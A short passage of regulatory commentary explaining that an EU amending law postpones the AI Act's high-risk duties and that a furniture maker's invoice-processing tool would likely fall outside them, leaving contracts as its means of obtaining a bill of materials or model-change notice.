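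These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

The Act doesn't list paying a timber vendor's invoice as a high-risk use, so Article 25 probably won't help the furniture maker even then. If the company wants a bill of materials for the extractor or notice before a model changes, it will have to ask for them in its contracts.
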